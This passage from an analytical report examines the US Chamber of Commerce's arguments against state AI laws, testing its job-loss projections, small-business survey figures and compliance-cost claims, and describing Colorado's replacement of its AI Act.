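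Small firms could still benefit indirectly from blocking such a law if the strictest states' rules limit which AI products customers elsewhere can buy, as the signers of the June letter argued. Other laws would affect small firms directly. Tomkowitz told New York City Council that its bills defined terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover customer service tools and other routine software. The Chamber has a good claim to speak for small business when it objects to a law like that, but a much weaker one when the law binds only a few AI developers.

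### The safety groups' own lobbying

Groups that want state AI laws also hire lobbyists and spend money on campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, promoted bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. The article is a conservative outlet's criticism of the safety groups, and the Chamber was not involved in it.

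In Nebraska the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March 2026. A Republican introduced the bill on 15 January, shortly after the groups registered their lobbyists. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. A few days later he introduced a bill that both groups supported. Encode also paid for a poll there and cited the results in mass text messages asking voters to press their representatives. In Tennessee the two groups, which are based in Washington and San Francisco, ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

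Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public overwhelmingly supports "responsible guardrails on AI" and that this probably explained why many officials had approached the project.

The article makes a convincing case that the groups coordinated, but it is weaker evidence that they bought the bills, because advocacy groups tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. Fiefia could have planned his bill long before the donation.

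The Secure AI Project, like the Chamber, can be criticized for not disclosing its donors. Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Neither group sells AI or would have to pay to comply with these laws, so neither has a company's financial motive. But a group that depends on donations to fight a danger has some reason to make that danger sound serious.

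Both sides also organise politicians to speak for them, as Encode and ARI did with the state legislators' letter against the moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the California Chamber, which is separate from the US Chamber, had drafted a letter in which 18 legislators criticised a state agency's proposed AI rules. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the California Chamber had drafted it.

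### How much an interest should count

Even if the Chamber works mainly for its largest donors, a company that sells in every state might still end up following the strictest state's law, and a small firm might still be unable to afford a lawyer. Those outcomes depend on how companies behave and what the laws require, not on the Chamber's motives.

A lobbyist's motive affects the choice of evidence. Lobbyists have a strong incentive to present the facts that help their client and no duty to mention the others. Everything Crenshaw says could therefore be accurate and still leave a misleading impression, so it is sensible to look for relevant facts he may have omitted.

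Some of the Chamber's claims need more scrutiny than others. Anyone can look up how many AI bills the states have introduced, so the source of that number hardly matters. A survey is harder to check, because whoever runs it chooses the questions and decides whom to ask. CIO Dive reported a Chamber finding that 65% of small-business owners worry about the cost of differing state laws. The Chamber's interest in the issue is a good reason to look closely at how it got that figure.

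People are also more believable when they say something that hurts their own case. Sean Heather, for example, admitted to Congress that he knew of no good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, although the question was friendly and he could have cited a large number. Dario Amodei's opposition to the moratorium is somewhat more credible for a similar reason, although Anthropic might also expect state rules to burden its competitors more.

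Public Citizen deserves the same scrutiny, because it campaigns against corporate lobbying and signed the letters against the moratorium. That gave it a reason to define AI lobbying broadly and describe the result dramatically. But Tanglis and O'Grady explained their method and used public filings, so a sceptic can repeat the count with a narrower definition.

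## Whether state AI laws cost what the Chamber says

In May 2025, Sean Heather had no good data on the cost of Colorado's AI law. By November, Crenshaw and Richards had written that the law would lead Colorado to lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030, and that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs if the law's effects were applied nationwide. They also reported that 65% of small businesses worried about conflicting state laws, and that new rules in California would cost small firms there nearly $16,000 a year.

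### 40,000 jobs in Colorado

The Colorado figure comes from the Common Sense Institute (CSI), a research group founded by business and community leaders that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise". *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) uses REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy. The user enters a change, such as higher costs in one industry, and REMI estimates how prices, investment and employment across the state would respond. The user has to supply the size of the cost increase, because REMI does not calculate how much a law raises costs.

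Young and colleagues assumed that the Colorado AI Act would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors that often make the kinds of decisions the act covered.

| Sector where costs rise by 1% | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 13,300 |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 11,000 |
| Financial services | 10,000 |
| Insurance | 2,600 |
| Education | 1,440 |
| Legal services | 1,000 |
| Total | About 39,300 |

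They said they chose 1% because they wanted to be conservative, had little data, and wanted to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. The result is therefore an estimate of what would happen if costs rose by 1%, and gives no evidence that they would. Crenshaw and Richards presented it as a projection of what the law "will cost", though CSI encouraged that reading by writing in its summary that the bill "would cause" the losses.

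It is hard to tell whether 1% is conservative. One per cent of a hospital's costs includes 1% of its wages, buildings and drugs, while the law applied only where AI played a substantial part in an important decision about someone. Young and colleagues acknowledged that the law would leave most job tasks unaffected, but their list of affected tasks in education includes using computers and audio-visual aids in presentations, which is unrelated to deciding who gets a place at a school.

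CSI also made a narrower estimate, for personnel decisions alone. Young and colleagues assumed that employers would have to spend 10% more on human resources technology, or about $99 million a year across the state, and the model projected 1,480 lost jobs in 2030. The 10% is another assumption, and the estimate leaves out lending, housing and medical decisions, so it cannot replace the larger one. At the same number of lost jobs per dollar, losing 40,000 jobs would require costs of very roughly $2.7 billion a year.

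The estimates for Colorado's technology companies depend even more on the assumptions. Young and colleagues drew on research on European venture capital after the EU's data protection law took effect. Their model projected 328 fewer jobs in 2030 if growth in Colorado's venture capital fell by 17%, and 764 fewer if it fell by about 40%. They then applied the 40% reduction to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which produced a loss of 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, a Colorado Sun opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber reposted, warned of losing 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion, which matches the largest of these estimates.

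CSI's analysis almost entirely omits the law's effects on consumers. If the law prevented faulty software from wrongly rejecting tenants, for example, that would be a benefit to weigh against any jobs lost.

### From one state to the whole country

Crenshaw and Richards wrote that CSI "also projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". The Chamber used REMI to scale that decline up to the whole country and estimated losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

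The Chamber called the 1% drop in productivity a projection, but CSI had borrowed the figure as an illustration, and neither had measured it. In a review of other groups' work, Young and colleagues described a Florida study as resting "solely on an empirical assumption of a 1% drop in productivity", then applied the same assumption to Colorado. That study was *The $38 Billion Mistake* (2025), by Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Longe assumed the drop without measuring it, writing that "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient" because regulation would stop them from using AI well.

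This 1% is also different from the 1% behind the 40,000 jobs figure, which was a rise in costs. Young and colleagues explained that it meant productivity growth Colorado would miss, not a fall from today's level. They defended it by citing estimates from the IMF, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. Taken at face value, those estimates make the assumption look large, because the loss from Colorado's law would have been two thirds of the highest estimated gain from AI and ten times the lowest. The assumption is easier to accept if the gains from AI recur every year and Colorado misses the 1% only once.

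Scaling up has a further problem. In CSI's productivity run, employment in Colorado rises at first, because less productive firms need more workers to produce the same amount, then falls as businesses move to more productive states. If every state had Colorado's law, they would have no such state to move to, although they could still lose business to foreign competitors. The Chamber may have adjusted for this, but Crenshaw and Richards did not explain how they did the scaling.

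The models also produce different estimates. Longe, who used a different model and added a separate loss for individual workers, estimated that Florida alone would lose $38 billion a year. Florida has about 6% of the national economy, so the Chamber's national estimate of $53.7 billion is modest by comparison.

Crenshaw and Richards also gave a smaller national estimate, saying that Colorado's requirements, applied nationwide, could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if small firms invested $100 billion a year in AI, 0.17% would be $170 million, or less than $2,000 for each lost job. The percentage may refer to something bigger, such as all business investment, but the article does not show the calculation.

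### What small firms told the Chamber

The 65% figure is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), C_TEC's annual survey. Teneo Research ran the survey online between 6 and 26 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, and questioned 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The sample is large but may not be typical. About 37% of the firms said they used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform, which suggests the survey reached owners who are unusually keen on new technology.

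The owners were responding to a statement that having to comply with "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs. Because the statement covered more than AI, someone who worried only about privacy law would have agreed. Crenshaw and Richards described the 65% as concern about "conflicting AI laws". That figure combines owners who agreed strongly with those who agreed somewhat.

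Agreement had risen by 14 percentage points in a year, but it rose just as sharply for several statements that had little to do with regulation. C_TEC asked whether technology had helped with five problems, including inflation and staffing, and agreement rose by 15 to 19 points on four of them. Part of the increase in worry may therefore come from a different mix of respondents, or from a greater readiness to agree with any statement in the survey.

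Another question asked owners to choose from a list of possible difficulties with rules on disclosure, risk assessment and human oversight, and 31% chose higher legal or compliance costs, up from 19% a year earlier. This is probably a better guide to how many firms have cost in mind. Another 26% were unsure whether such rules would apply to them, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). This supports the Chamber's argument because a firm may have to pay for advice just to learn that it is exempt.

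Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's, and that "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. The published answers don't quite match. Owners could choose as many effects as they liked:

- 33% said that using AI would become more expensive.
- 29% would use fewer types of AI platform.
- 28% would use AI for fewer tasks.
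- 21% would be less likely to use AI.

The one-third figure is the share of owners who expect higher costs, not the share who plan to cut back. The one-fifth figure can't be added to the others because the groups overlap. The share who would cut back could still be above a third, since some owners may have chosen fewer platforms and others fewer tasks.

The Chamber overstated the survey's findings further in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Defining the future of business*, a review of its achievements, which credits the survey with "proving" that patchwork regulation would hurt 77% of small businesses using AI. Those businesses had agreed that limiting their access to AI would hurt them, and the survey statement did not mention states or differing laws. Crenshaw was more careful when he told Retail Dive that a patchwork "could inhibit adoption and growth".

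Such worry can hurt businesses if it keeps owners from buying useful software. But the owners were forecasting, and none of them could report what the Colorado AI Act had cost, because it was not yet in force.

### California's $16,000

The compliance figure for California has a firmer basis. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, puts a small business's continuing costs at $16,377 a year for ten years, slightly above the "nearly $16,000" that Crenshaw and Richards cite. It also estimates initial costs of $6,058 to $38,225, which Crenshaw and Richards left out.

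Their article is wrong about which businesses would pay. They wrote that the rules would "saddle small businesses in California" with the cost, and that the 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would have to absorb significant costs to operate in every market. The agency expected the rules to affect between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses in California. The rules generally cover only firms that have revenue above about $28 million or meet another threshold, such as handling the personal data of a very large number of people, so the coffee shop owner in their article would almost certainly owe nothing.

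The $16,377 covers cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments as well as rules on automated decisions. Crenshaw and Richards mentioned the privacy and cybersecurity requirements, but they used the total as evidence of what a patchwork of AI laws costs.

The agency estimated that California's rules would cost affected businesses a total of $4.8 billion over ten years, or $480 million a year. CSI's 1% assumption implies several times as much for Colorado, which has a far smaller economy. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since Colorado's law would have covered many employers too small to fall under California's rules. The agency's estimates have also changed a great deal. Its assessment of an earlier draft put the first year's cost alone at $3.5 billion (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024).

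Businesses thought even that estimate was too low. In comments published by the California Chamber (CalChamber, 2024), they accused the agency of underestimating auditors' pay and ignoring out-of-state companies that sell to Californians. The second complaint matters for the US Chamber's argument because those companies would pay to comply with another state's law.

According to the comments, the agency also overstated the savings from less cybercrime, partly through an arithmetic error. The final statement puts the benefits at $282 billion over ten years, nearly 60 times the costs. That ratio depends heavily on how much cybercrime the rules prevent, so it is little evidence of whether rules on automated decisions are worth their cost. The statement also projects 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028, which happens to equal one of the Chamber's national figures, but 358,000 more by 2037.

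### How far the laws differ

In a 2025 letter to the Senate, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill*, the California Privacy Protection Agency and six state attorneys general disputed the idea of a patchwork of state laws. They called the concern "overstated" because states copy one another. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to report data breaches, and every state now has one. Nearly 20 states have passed general privacy laws since California passed its own in 2018. Shortly before the letter, regulators from seven states formed a group to coordinate their work.

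The Chamber's own survey report partly supports this. It recommends that Congress base a national privacy law on the "Consensus State Approach" of states such as Virginia, Texas and Kentucky, which could hardly exist if every state had written a completely different law. But similar laws can still differ in ways that cost money. A company that loses the data of customers in all fifty states has to check fifty sets of deadlines and definitions, even if the laws are based on the same original.

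Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that the complaint "rings hollow" because other consumer industries cope with local rules. That is a good reply to the claim that companies cannot comply, but not to the claim that complying is expensive.

Counts of bills exaggerate the problem because a bill that fails imposes no compliance costs, although companies may pay lobbyists to follow it. Retail Dive cited a Brookings Institution count of 260 AI measures introduced in the states by late June 2025, of which 22 had passed. Crenshaw and Richards's figure of over 1,100 covers more of the year and probably uses a looser definition.

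*Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, compares several state laws on automated decisions, which have converged in some ways and diverged in others. Colorado's new law and California's rules exempt many of the same routine uses, and both give people rights over their data. California also lets people opt out of automated decisions, which Colorado does not. Connecticut's law focuses on employment, so an employer in all three states would need to follow related but distinct rules.

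### Colorado replaces its law

CSI's forecast was never tested because the Colorado AI Act never took effect. The legislature had already delayed the Act from February to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

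The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision. Someone who gets a bad result can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider. The rejected tenant would keep much of her right to challenge the decision and could still rely on the state's ordinary discrimination law, but the landlord would no longer have to check the program for bias in advance.

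Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws and was unhappy with the second. Woodruff (2026) reported in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* that he blamed spending by technology companies and the Trump administration's opposition to such rules. He complained that the bill had "no testing, no requirements" and only told people that a program had made a decision. He did not single out Crenshaw or the US Chamber.

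The Colorado Chamber was more directly involved. It recommended the task force that Governor Jared Polis set up and that drafted the bill, and its president, Loren Furman, was a member. Woodruff noted that the task force held some meetings in private. Furman praised the result as proof of what "the right people in the room" could do.

Consumer groups were divided. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, another member, defended the bill as a compromise by all sides. EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objected to the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements" and to exemptions for many of the industries likely to use the technology. It also pointed out that people could not sue under the law themselves.

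The Colorado Sun piece cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report as evidence that the original law had already helped start a "tech-exodus". Companies can change their plans before a law takes effect, but they also move for reasons such as taxes, wages and housing costs, so departures alone would not show that the law caused them.

In *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 13 July letter to the attorney general, Crenshaw warned that officials could read the replacement law more broadly than any comparable law in the world. His concern had some basis. Arnold & Porter noted that the law's definition of automated technology could cover conventional scoring tools that the old, AI-specific definition might have missed.

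He asked the state to accept compliance with California's rules, or with certain other recognised frameworks, as compliance with its own. This would reduce the cost of differing laws without action by Congress. He also wanted exemptions for credit underwriting and fraud detection that federal law already regulates.

His proposal on human involvement would narrow the law much more. He argued that the law should not apply when a person reviews a program's output and exercises independent judgment, even if that person "frequently" agrees with it. The test would be whether the reviewer could overrule the program, even if they rarely did. A letting agent who followed the tenant-screening score in 99 of 100 cases might then fall outside the law, and the tenant would lose her rights to an explanation and an appeal. Some limit of this kind is reasonable, because otherwise any use of a spreadsheet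 might count, but a company could easily meet this one on paper.

On the same day, EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups asked the attorney general to close loopholes in the law. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law might override even the new version of the law. Crenshaw warned in his letter that small businesses might abandon AI tools or leave the Colorado market, but he did not estimate how many would or what compliance would cost them.
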